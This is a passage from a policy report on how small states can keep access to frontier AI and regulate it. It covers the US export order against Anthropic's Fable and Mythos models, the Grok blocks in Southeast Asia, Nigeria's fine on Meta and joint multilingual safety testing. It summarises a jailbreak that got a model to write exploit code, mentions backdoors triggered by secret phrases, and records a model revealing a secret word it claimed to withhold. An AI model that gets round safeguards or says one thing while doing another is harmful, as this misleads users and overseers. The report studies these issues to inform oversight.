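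The way Anthropic chose partners would tend to leave small states out. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which is more than the combined population of Kenya and Rwanda. Small states still benefit when a partner fixes an operating system or browser that they also use, and by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But nobody outside the country is likely to scan software written for one country's tax office or identity register.

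On 6 October 2026, Anthropic launched an expanded programme through which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. A small state's cyber defence team can therefore apply, though the company still decides who qualifies.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few Glasswing partners could use Mythos. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

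Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter said Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and could face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

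#### The legal basis

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two sources of authority in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

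Both raise the same difficulty because only the text of the prompt and the answer crosses the border when a user queries a model. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had not treated remote access to cloud software as an export, and a bill now before Congress would give it power over such access. Mayer Brown also finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners.

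The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough. With a lot of work, engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt that version.

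A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later. The order's weak legal basis would have been little help to a foreign ministry that relied on the model, because an American court would probably have taken longer to decide the case than the outage lasted.

#### The reason for it

Reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. According to Bloomberg, he did not explain why they were necessary. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that he pointed to possible use by Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Both can be true if he named the danger without giving evidence for it.

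Researchers at Amazon triggered the suspension by reporting a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called this a narrow problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall.

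Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. If the results are accurate, the order withheld from foreigners an ability they could get elsewhere.

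Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to the procedure and wants a law that makes such decisions transparent and ties them to technical facts. The company was already in a dispute with Washington. Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, recounts that Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, after which the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Nothing published shows that this led to the June order, but a foreign government has to allow for the possibility that a dispute between Washington and a supplier will interrupt the government's service.

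### How access came back

Lutnick restored access in stages. The first letter, on 26 June, waived the licence for named organisations and their foreign employees (Reddie, 2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* puts the number of organisations at around 100.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
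| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 US organisations, mainly operators and defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Anthropic announced that access was restored, though a day earlier it was still discussing its foreign partners with the government |

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and says it stops the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

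Anthropic also made broader commitments to give US officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. US officials will see its misuse reports before publication, whereas Kenyans learned about the influence operation on their own politics only from the published report. The order did not produce all of these commitments, since some continue nearly two years of voluntary cooperation. Even so, the episode is a clear example of the shadow of hierarchy. The US government showed that it could close Anthropic's market, and within three weeks the company had promised to share information and cooperate on testing.

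Other governments got no such promises. Britain's institute had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, but that did not give Britain a say in whether its citizens could use the model. Even a capable state can inspect a model and still lose access to it.

#### Effects outside the United States

The suspension probably did little practical damage. Fable had been public for three days, so few institutions depended on it. However, some of America's allies lost a tool for cyber defence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A longer suspension of an older model would have done much more harm, particularly to a ministry that had built its services around free credits, as one in Rwanda might.

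The order had more effect on what governments expect. Indian officials raised the risk of sudden cut-offs with Washington later that month, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes Indian companies rethinking their reliance on American models. Abdillahi writes that African governments learned about the order from the news.

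Foreign customers have reason to expect more restrictions. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another American developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and gave the government their names. The developer called this a short-term step. The government did not need a formal order, so a foreign customer would have had no order to challenge.

Commercial pressure works in the other direction because American developers want foreign customers. Members of Congress warned the Commerce Department in a letter on 18 June that the action raised questions about American competitiveness (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Small states have little of this influence, but they benefit when larger customers threaten to go elsewhere.

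### The terms on which Washington offers access

The same government wants other countries to use American AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) promises allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies" and rejects global governance of AI. Three programmes implement this offer.

Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies propose complete packages of computing hardware, models and applications for sale abroad. ML Strategies explains that several departments, including State and Defense, help review the proposals. A buyer may find a package easier than assembling the parts, but could come to depend on one group of suppliers for every part.

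The United States has bilateral agreements called Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, Munga (2026) lists no deals with African countries and argues that Kenya should get the first. She thinks Washington needs African partners because China already dominates the continent's digital infrastructure. If she is right, Kenya has bargaining power and could ask for notice of cut-offs and a share in testing as well as investment.

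Pax Silica is the broadest of the three. The United States started it in December 2025 with six other countries to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and other things that AI needs. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories of its founding declaration by August 2026. The separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which deals with regulation, has 35 signatories.

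#### What the AI statement says about regulation

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in the version published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, does not prohibit any kind of rule, set up a body to settle disputes or attach a penalty. In it, governments "support" policies that advance innovation and investment, and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". Elsewhere the statement uses the verbs plan, seek, endeavour and intend. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) uses stronger language, saying that the signatories "commit" to pro-growth policies over strict rules, which suggests that they gave up some freedom to regulate.

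A signatory could therefore still require tests before a model's release, demand incident reports or ban a product. It could even defend such rules by citing the statement, which favours AI that is "secure and trusted". But an American official who disliked a proposed law could apply political pressure by reminding the government of what it had signed, and a state that hoped for chips or investment might drop the law.

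The United States and India signed an earlier statement in February 2026, which Helberg described in stronger terms. Lokmat Times quotes him as saying that both sides "pledge to adopt and mainstream" regulatory regimes that promote innovation and investment. Pledging to adopt such regimes goes further than supporting them, though nothing in his description suggests that either side could enforce the pledge.

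The June statement is equally weak as a promise of access. Governments signed it on 25 June, when the order still barred their citizens from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The signatories say they intend to work together to expand access to computing power, but the statement does not mention suspensions, notice or appeals. Membership of Pax Silica had not protected anyone from the order either. In March, Carnegie Endowment (2026) had praised the initiative for offering India technology without the licensing requirements that the Biden administration had planned for chips, but three months later Anthropic needed a licence to let Indians use its newest models.

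In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes complaints that the initiative is non-binding and centred on the United States, but is still optimistic about its prospects. Because it is non-binding, a state with weak regulatory capacity remains free to regulate, but Washington can also cut off that state's access.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Washington or the developer decides. Encryption provides a precedent. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and its companies sold weaker versions abroad. Abdillahi attributes the end of those controls partly to open-source alternatives, which made the controls hard to enforce, and partly to European pressure and commercial demand.

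The value of this fallback depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier, which varies by task. Kimi K2.7, whose developer Moonshot AI has released the weights of earlier Kimi models, matched Fable on the tasks in the Amazon report. But Anthropic's point was that those tasks were ordinary, so the result does not show that the two models are equally capable. India's Sarvam has released open models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, but The Next Web judges it to be far behind both Fable and Mythos.

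Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models, with the most powerful cyber abilities, within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027). It did not say how many would have open weights. The UN Today commentary forecasts that open equivalents of today's best models could be widely available in less than a year. A lag of that length would matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against attackers with the newest models, but very little to an office that uses AI to summarise letters.

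Downloaded models are harder to oversee. Many of Fable's protections, including the classifier that Anthropic added in June, run on the company's own computers, and the company can update them for every user at once. People who run a downloaded model don't have these protections unless they install their own, and no company keeps records of what they do. If whoever wrote the Kenyan tweets had used a downloaded model on their own machine, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have had evidence to find.

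A ministry can restore some of this for its own services by keeping logs, filtering requests and assigning someone to read the alerts. It also gains the chance to test a fixed copy as often as it likes. But it cannot monitor the copies that others in the country run.

Chinese models bring further risks. Abdillahi mentions content controls that serve the Chinese state and past allegations of hidden access in Chinese-supplied infrastructure, and concludes that switching to China would only replace one foreign dependence with another. This is true of a service hosted in China, but less so of a downloaded model, which Beijing could not switch off. Testers could look for slanted political answers, but they might miss a hidden fault that only a secret phrase triggers.

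### Several suppliers

Using more than one developer helps most when different governments control them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each developer has a 4% chance every year of a serious interruption for its own reasons, and that each home government has a 3% chance every year of cutting foreigners off from all its country's models. The chance that a ministry loses all its suppliers in the same year is then as follows.

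| Suppliers | Calculation | Chance of losing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 1 − (0.96 × 0.97) | 6.9% |
| Two in the same country | 0.03 + (0.97 × 0.04²) | 3.2% |
| Two in different countries | 0.069² | 0.5% |

An older Anthropic model or a second American supplier would have been an adequate backup in June, because the order covered only two models from one company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to find out which of their systems call the newest models, since some may switch to a new release automatically, and to check whether a replacement needs new validation before they move work to it. A small ministry could do most of this in a few weeks without buying anything.

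Each added supplier makes oversight harder, because the ministry has to test more models and follow more incident reports. But the ministry can also compare the models' answers to the same questions, which may expose faults that a developer has missed or not disclosed.

### Regional computing centres

Several countries could share a data centre, or require developers to run their models in one as a condition of serving banks and hospitals. This would keep data in the region and might make the service faster. It would not have prevented the June suspension, because American export controls apply to the company and its technology wherever the computers are. Abdillahi also warns that such a requirement could lead developers to avoid small markets.

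A shared centre gives much better protection when it runs open-weight models. Its operator would hold the usage records that a foreign developer normally keeps, so it could look for misuse and report incidents to the member states. This partly replaces the missing developer, provided the centre has staff who can recognise misuse and rules to stop governments from using the records to spy on their critics.

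The chips are another source of dependence. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, proposed a system for continuously verifying where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that G42 offered it as a model for other Pax Silica countries. A poorer region that wanted the same chips might have to accept similar checks, which would let the United States inspect the region's computers without giving the region a way to inspect American developers.

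Abdillahi estimates that African countries would need five to ten years to develop AI capacity together through shared computing and research. They could rent computers sooner, but the owner would be another supplier who could cut them off.

### Negotiated guarantees

India has come closest to getting a guarantee. In Washington in June, its officials asked for more predictable access (Patel, 2026, *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*). S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, then said the United States had assured India that it would not cut off access once given (Deccan Chronicle, *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*). Neither government appears to have published a text of the assurance. Few countries could get even an oral assurance, and one with no stated exceptions is unlikely to hold in a real security scare.

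A developer cannot promise more than its government allows. Anthropic objected to the June order but obeyed it the same day, and the order would have overridden any contract. A developer can still offer help during an interruption, such as continued access to an older model that the ministry has already tested.

A government could instead ask Washington to agree to a limited exemption in advance. Lutnick's letter of 26 June shows that American officials can exempt a list of named organisations from an order. A country might ask them to list its main hospitals, electricity company and cyber defence team, and in return accept security checks on who uses the models. Washington may be more willing to grant this than a general promise, because it would know whom it was exempting.

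Such a guarantee would improve use access without adding oversight. If it were too strict, it could do harm by keeping a model in service after somebody had found a dangerous fault. It should therefore allow withdrawals for safety, with the evidence going to the affected government as well as the developer.

Abdillahi wants African states to negotiate as a bloc, through the African Union or the institutions of the continent's free trade area. She considers this the only option fast enough to influence the decisions Washington is making now, although she admits that these bodies move slowly. A ministry can download an open-weight model and start testing it within days, without waiting for these bodies. A working substitute would also strengthen the bloc's position.

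## Blocking Grok in Southeast Asia, fining Meta in Nigeria

A state that hosts no frontier developer can also shut one out of its own market. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised images of women and children. Nigeria instead fined Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, $220 million in July 2024 over its treatment of Nigerian users. That case concerns data and competition, not frontier AI, but a government that penalised an AI developer might also face a long investigation, an appeal and a threat by the company to leave.

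### Three blocks in a week

Grok answers requests on X, Musk's social media platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok generate an image of them undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children this way.

Malaysia's communications regulator issued notices on 3 and 8 January demanding better safeguards. It acted under existing law, including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which restricts obscene content online. According to Newswav's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia*, X's replies on 7 and 9 January relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator objected that this did not address risks in Grok's design.

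On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed within a day. The Philippines announced a block on 15 January, calling the undressing feature a cybercrime, and the block took effect the next day. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) reports that the telecoms regulator cut off access within 24 hours of the government's request.

None of the three governments needed a new AI law to block Grok. Trajano (2026) points out in *Grok* that they had all restricted websites before, over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they already had the legal powers and practical experience. She thinks this explains the blocks better than religious conservatism does, because other conservative countries faced similar images and did less.

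### What the companies promised and who checked

All three governments restored access within about three weeks.

| Country | Blocked | Restored | What the company promised | What the government relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Conditional return announced 31 January | Stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter enforcement of its policies and a process for handling incidents | A letter from X Corp, with continuous testing by the ministry to follow |
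| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | The required safety measures were already in place | A meeting on 21 January and X's own confirmation |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | No more image manipulation that could create deepfakes, and no pornographic material | A review by several agencies, using information from xAI |

Indonesia set the clearest conditions for restoring access to Grok. In ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, a senior official describes X Corp's letter as "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and threatens to block Grok again if the ministry finds violations. *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (Carmona, 2026) adds that the ministry promised to test each of the company's measures continuously.

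"We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied," a Philippine government official said in Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). However, the same article reports that the government concluded xAI had dealt with the immediate misuse "based on information provided by xAI". The block lasted five days, which left little time for independent testing.

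None of the three governments appears to have published test results. A basic test would have been cheap. Officials could have given Grok photographs of consenting adults, asked it to undress them, recorded its responses and repeated the test every month.

There was good reason to test whether the new limits X announced on 14 January worked. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that they were not yet working.

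### How much the blocks changed

X made its main concession on 14 January, when it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW reports that this applied to every user. X also said it would block some requests based on the user's location. According to LexisNexis, users could no longer generate images of people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal.

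The Philippine block cannot have caused this concession, because it came two days later. Indonesia and Malaysia had already acted, but so had richer governments. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The possible penalties include a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue and a court order blocking the site in Britain (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The European Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, and California's attorney general opened an investigation shortly before X's announcement.

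Indonesia and Malaysia could threaten only X's business in their own markets, while Britain could threaten a share of its global revenue. Pressure from Britain and California therefore probably explains more of the worldwide concession than the two blocks do. If so, Southeast Asian users benefited from threats by larger governments that their own governments could not make.

The blocks may still have contributed. X's early responses were weak. It answered Malaysia's notices by pointing to user reports, and on 8 January it limited image generation to paying subscribers, which Britain's technology secretary told Sky News was "insulting" because people could still pay for it, according to Michigan Public (2026). X restricted editing for everyone only after two countries had blocked Grok and Britain had begun a formal investigation. Because so many governments acted within days of each other,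 the timing does not show how much effect each had.

The blocks are more likely to have led to the local commitments that followed, including X Corp's letter to Indonesia and its meeting with Malaysian officials. The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026) reports that xAI agreed to modify Grok for the Philippine market. As written, its promise to stop manipulating content there went further than the worldwide limits. But if nobody tests whether xAI keeps that promise, it may only describe changes the company had already made.

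### What a block cannot reveal

Blocking a service stops people from using it but does not reveal how the developer trained the model, what tests it ran or how many people work on safety. The government can learn these things only from the company, a former employee or another regulator.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators more information by requiring very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had produced three annual reports without assessing Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Though poor, the reports gave her evidence that X had failed to consider an obvious danger. Blocking Grok did not by itself give Southeast Asian officials comparable evidence.

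Legal rights to information do not guarantee a quick result. The Commission opened its formal investigation of Grok on 26 January, and Vergnolle wrote in December that it was still undecided. Ofcom's case was also still open in October, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that many chatbots fall partly or entirely outside Britain's law because it depends on features such as search or contact between users.

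After the EU fined X in December 2025 in a separate case about advertising records and researchers' access to data, X agreed to changes that an independent auditor would examine. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that an EU advisory board considered the audit measures insufficient. Even so, the EU got more from X than the Southeast Asian governments, which received a letter and assurances.

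A government that blocked a service could get similar information by refusing to restore it until the company handed over its test results, explained what went wrong and named a contact who had to answer further questions. It could also commission its own sample of the model's output. AI Forensics, a research group, sampled Grok's output without access to xAI's systems. It examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week around New Year, and Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire". Repeating that study after the service returned would have shown whether the new limits worked, though not what else the model could do.

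### Nigeria's case against Meta

Nigeria's case began with a change to WhatsApp's privacy policy. ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024) dates the start of the investigation to May 2021. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) says 2020, but it also says its joint investigation with the data protection commission took 38 months. The order came in July 2024, 38 months after May 2021, so ARTICLE 19's date fits better.

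The investigators concluded that Meta had used Nigerians' data without their consent, treated them worse than users in other countries, and abused its dominant position to force its privacy policies on people. Meta offered changes in April 2024, but the FCCPC considered them inadequate. On 19 July it imposed the $220 million penalty and ordered Meta to change its practices.

Meta appealed to Nigeria's competition tribunal, which upheld the penalty on 25 April 2025. According to NDR's *Tribunal Upholds Consumer Protection Commission’s Fine Against Facebook/WhatsApp*, the tribunal sided with the FCCPC on almost all the disputed points. It also awarded the FCCPC $35,000 towards the cost of its investigation. That is less than $1,000 for each month of work, so the investigation probably cost much more.

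Two other Nigerian regulators had imposed penalties of their own. BusinessDay gives these figures:

| Regulator | Amount demanded |
|---|---|
| Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | $220 million, plus $35,000 in costs |
| Advertising Regulatory Council of Nigeria | 60 billion naira ($37.5 million) |
| Nigeria Data Protection Commission | $32.8 million |
| Total | $290.3 million |

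Meta warned in court filings that it "may be forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to reduce the risk of enforcement. The warning, as quoted by BusinessDay, did not mention WhatsApp, whose policy had prompted the FCCPC's case. The FCCPC replied that leaving the country would not free Meta from its liabilities.

The tribunal ruled for the regulator in the appeal over the largest penalty. The accounts by BusinessDay and the FCCPC record what the regulators demanded, but not what Meta eventually paid. They are therefore good evidence that Nigeria can investigate a global company and defend its decision before a tribunal, but much weaker evidence that it can collect a fine.

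An AI developer would be harder to investigate than Meta was. WhatsApp's privacy policy was public, and officials could compare how Meta treated people in Nigeria and elsewhere. But the most important evidence of whether a developer had ignored signs that its model was dangerous would be in the developer's own records. The Meta case also took almost four years from the start of the investigation to the tribunal's ruling, and a developer would probably replace its model several times in that period.

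### What each side loses from exclusion

A firm cooperates with a government when this costs less than the penalty it expects for refusing (c < p × S in the earlier notation). With a block, the penalty is the profit the firm loses in that country. But p also depends on whether the firm believes the government will carry out its threat and keep the block in place. That is believable only if

H > G

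where H is the harm that the government expects the block to prevent and G is what the country loses by going without the service.

G was small for Grok because most people could use another chatbot, and a government could block Grok without blocking X. Blocking Facebook and Instagram would harm a country far more, because people would lose touch with friends and small businesses would lose customers, and a competitor could not quickly replace these connections. Nigeria's regulators asked for money and changes in conduct, so the country could punish Meta without giving up the services.

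Meta used Nigeria's reliance on its services as leverage when it warned that it might leave. A firm that knows its absence would hurt a country can make this threat, and the public may then blame the regulator. The Press Council of South Africa's *Meta* (2025) describes this as a choice between "no rights or no services" and accuses Meta of using its dominance to resist oversight in other countries too.

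Leaving hurts the firm too, and it may still have to pay the fine. The table uses Nigeria's $220 million penalty, but the other figures are invented, including the $50 million cost of changing the firm's practices.

| Result for the firm | Market worth $500 million in future profits | Market worth $200 million in future profits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, pay the fine and change its practices | Gains $230 million | Loses $70 million |
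| Leave and avoid the fine | $0 | $0 |
| Leave but still pay the fine | Loses $220 million | Loses $220 million |
| Best choice if leaving avoids the fine | Stay | Leave |
| Best choice if the fine follows it abroad | Stay | Stay |

A company's threat to leave the larger market is a bluff whether or not the government could still collect the fine, but in the smaller market it is a bluff only if the government could. The FCCPC was therefore sensible to reply that Meta would remain liable, but to collect the fine Nigeria would need to find assets within its reach or persuade a foreign court to help. Foreign courts are often unwilling to enforce another state's fines. An AI developer with no office or bank account in the country would have even less to seize.

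A ministry that has built its health services around one developer's model would be closer to Nigeria's position than to Indonesia's, unless it has a tested replacement ready.

Pressure from the developer's home government can discourage a state from regulating. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to enforce their platform rules less strictly. A small state that depends on American aid or investment might find similar pressure harder to resist.

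### Why several states can get more than one

Joint action gives a firm more to lose and can also change the kind of fix it chooses. xAI's agreement to modify Grok for the Philippines and X's geoblock were both local changes, which a company can make without changing the service everywhere.

Suppose (with invented figures) that a firm loses $2 million for each country that excludes it, a local fix costs $1 million per country, and a worldwide fix costs $10 million.

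| Countries threatening a block | Loss from exclusion | Cost of local fixes | Cost of a worldwide fix | What the firm does if local fixes are acceptable | What it does if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $1 million | $10 million | Makes one local fix | Accepts the block |
| 3 | $6 million | $3 million | $10 million | Makes three local fixes | Accepts the blocks |
| 12 | $24 million | $12 million | $10 million | Fixes the service worldwide | Fixes the service worldwide |

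It takes eleven countries to make the worldwide fix cheaper for the firm if they accept local fixes, but only six if they agree to reject them. A group of fewer than six that insists on a worldwide fix gets no fix at all, only the block. The group also has to stay together, because the firm could offer one member a local fix and reduce the pressure from the rest.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within a week of each other but restored access separately, on different terms. Trajano wants the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to set shared rules on sexual deepfakes and child protection, including risk assessments, safer design of image tools and talks with regulators before a product enters the market. She warns that separate national bans could leave people unprotected wherever safeguards are weakest. Even when many countries act together, users may get around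 a block or move to less regulated services.

The countries in a coalition need different kinds of help. Malaysia's regulator was able to explain why X's safeguards were inadequate, and Nigeria's was able to run a three-year investigation and defend it on appeal, so neither country is a good example of a state with almost no regulatory capacity. A country without experienced lawyers or investigators might still be able to order telecoms companies to block a website. Shared rules and tests would help it decide when a block was justified.

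### The risk of censorship

A government could use the power that blocked Grok to block a newspaper's website or a chatbot that criticised the president. It can also call an inconvenient answer harmful and demand changes before restoring access. The developer may agree in order to stay in the market, and users may never learn that the answers have changed.

Officials therefore need this power, but it should have limits. In Britain, Ofcom must ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, and the court may do so only if the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. New images of victims could spread before a full hearing, so a law could allow a short emergency block that expires unless a court approves it. Requiring officials to publish their evidence and the company's promises would also make it harder to pass off political demands as child safety measures.

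Even Britain's safeguards did not persuade Musk, who accused the government of wanting an excuse for censorship. Any firm facing regulation has an interest in making that accusation. Governments can answer it more easily when the law names a specific harm, such as sexual images of children, than when it prohibits offensive content in vague terms.

### Kenya's and Nigeria's draft AI laws

Blocks and fines usually come after somebody has been hurt. Schwab and colleagues point out that whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. A rule for developers could therefore prevent harm that a government could otherwise stop only after it had begun.

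The Kenyan and Nigerian bills would put duties on companies that supply AI systems. Schwab and colleagues consider these duties among the most demanding in their sample, but neither bill had become law by 30 July 2026, when their search ended.

Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that countries without a frontier developer can do much to control the companies that build the models. He argues that even the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that the US government treats control over American AI development as a strategic necessity. He thinks these countries would achieve more by regulating how people use AI. Kenya and Nigeria would find it even harder to enforce rules against frontier developers if he is right about the EU.

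Some duties could still work. Nigeria has already penalised a company as large as Meta and won the appeal. The Grok blocks got a company to negotiate with the governments of three countries that host no frontier developer. A law can also have an effect before anyone enforces it. X promised to geoblock the images only where they were illegal, so a country without such a law would have had no claim to that protection.

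Much depends on whether officials can detect a breach. The duties in the table are examples of what a provider law could contain and are not taken from the two drafts.

| Possible duty | How officials could detect a breach | Penalty within the state's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Register and name a local representative | Check the register | Exclude the provider from government contracts |
| Prevent a banned type of image | Enter test requests and record the answers | Block the feature or the service |
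| Report serious incidents | Compare the provider's reports with complaints, news reports and disclosures abroad | A fine, if the provider has local revenue or assets |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Ask for the test report, though the state may be unable to confirm it | Keep the model out of public services |

Registration is the easiest of these duties to enforce, and it makes the others easier to enforce by giving officials someone to contact. X Corp was already a registered provider in Indonesia, so the ministry could demand compliance under existing obligations when it negotiated Grok's return. Duties to test for rare dangers are the hardest to enforce, because a developer could send a reassuring report that nobody in the country could check.

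## Joint testing through the international network of AI institutes

A country that cannot check a developer's safety report on its own could share testers with other countries. Nine countries and the European Union already do some of this through a network of their AI institutes. Kenya is a member, and the network's joint tests have covered Swahili.

### What membership gives Kenya

The United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists the other members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not rich. It took part from the first meeting, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International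 AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

In December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of testing.

Membership gives Kenya's officials colleagues to learn from, shared testing software and a part in designing the tests. It does not appear to give them inspection access. The US and British institutes get early access through their own agreements with developers, and nothing in the Network's published work extends that access to other members. The Network also cannot penalise developers.

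Public information on the institutes' resources is poor. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the average budget at $10 million and the average staff at a few dozen, but cites no source. Even an accurate average would be of little use for estimating the resources of Kenya's institute, because it would include Britain's, which is much larger.

### Three joint tests

The US, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, a pilot, in October and November 2024. According to NIST, they tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three existing question sets, including ones on school mathematics and reading comprehension. They wanted to compare methods, such as how much randomness each team allowed in the model's answers.

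The second test, published in February 2025, asked whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. It worked like this:

1. Members took about 700 English prompts from existing test sets and translated them into nine languages, including Kiswahili. The prompts dealt with privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks.
2. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.
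3. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable.
4. People fluent in each language reviewed the answers, and their verdict counted if they disagreed with the automated judge.

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), reviewers accepted on average 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's, but the paper does not identify which model received which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them.

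Kenya's reviewers found faults that a score would not explain. In one case, a model said it would not reveal a secret word but revealed it anyway. Models answered some Kiswahili questions entirely in English. The automated judge also made mistakes, such as recording no refusal when an answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

The same exercise tested Mistral Large's skill at cyberattacks, mainly in English, with some tasks in Japanese and Korean. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against using either set of results to judge whether a model is safe to release.

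### Testing agents in Kiswahili

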